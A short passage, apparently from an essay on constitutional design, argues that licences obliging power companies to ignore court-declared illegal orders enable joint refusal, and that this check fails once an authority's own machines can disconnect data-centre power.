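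Common knowledge makes a joint refusal possible but doesn't guarantee it. After a public ruling, each power company might still expect the others to give in, and if they all expected this, they would all give in. The founders could make refusal easier by requiring every company, in its licence, to ignore any order a named court has declared illegal. Each company would then have a reason to expect the others to refuse.

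This threatens the authority only while it needs the companies. If its own machines can enter a data centre and disconnect the power, officials can ignore the refusal, the ruling and everyone who read the log.
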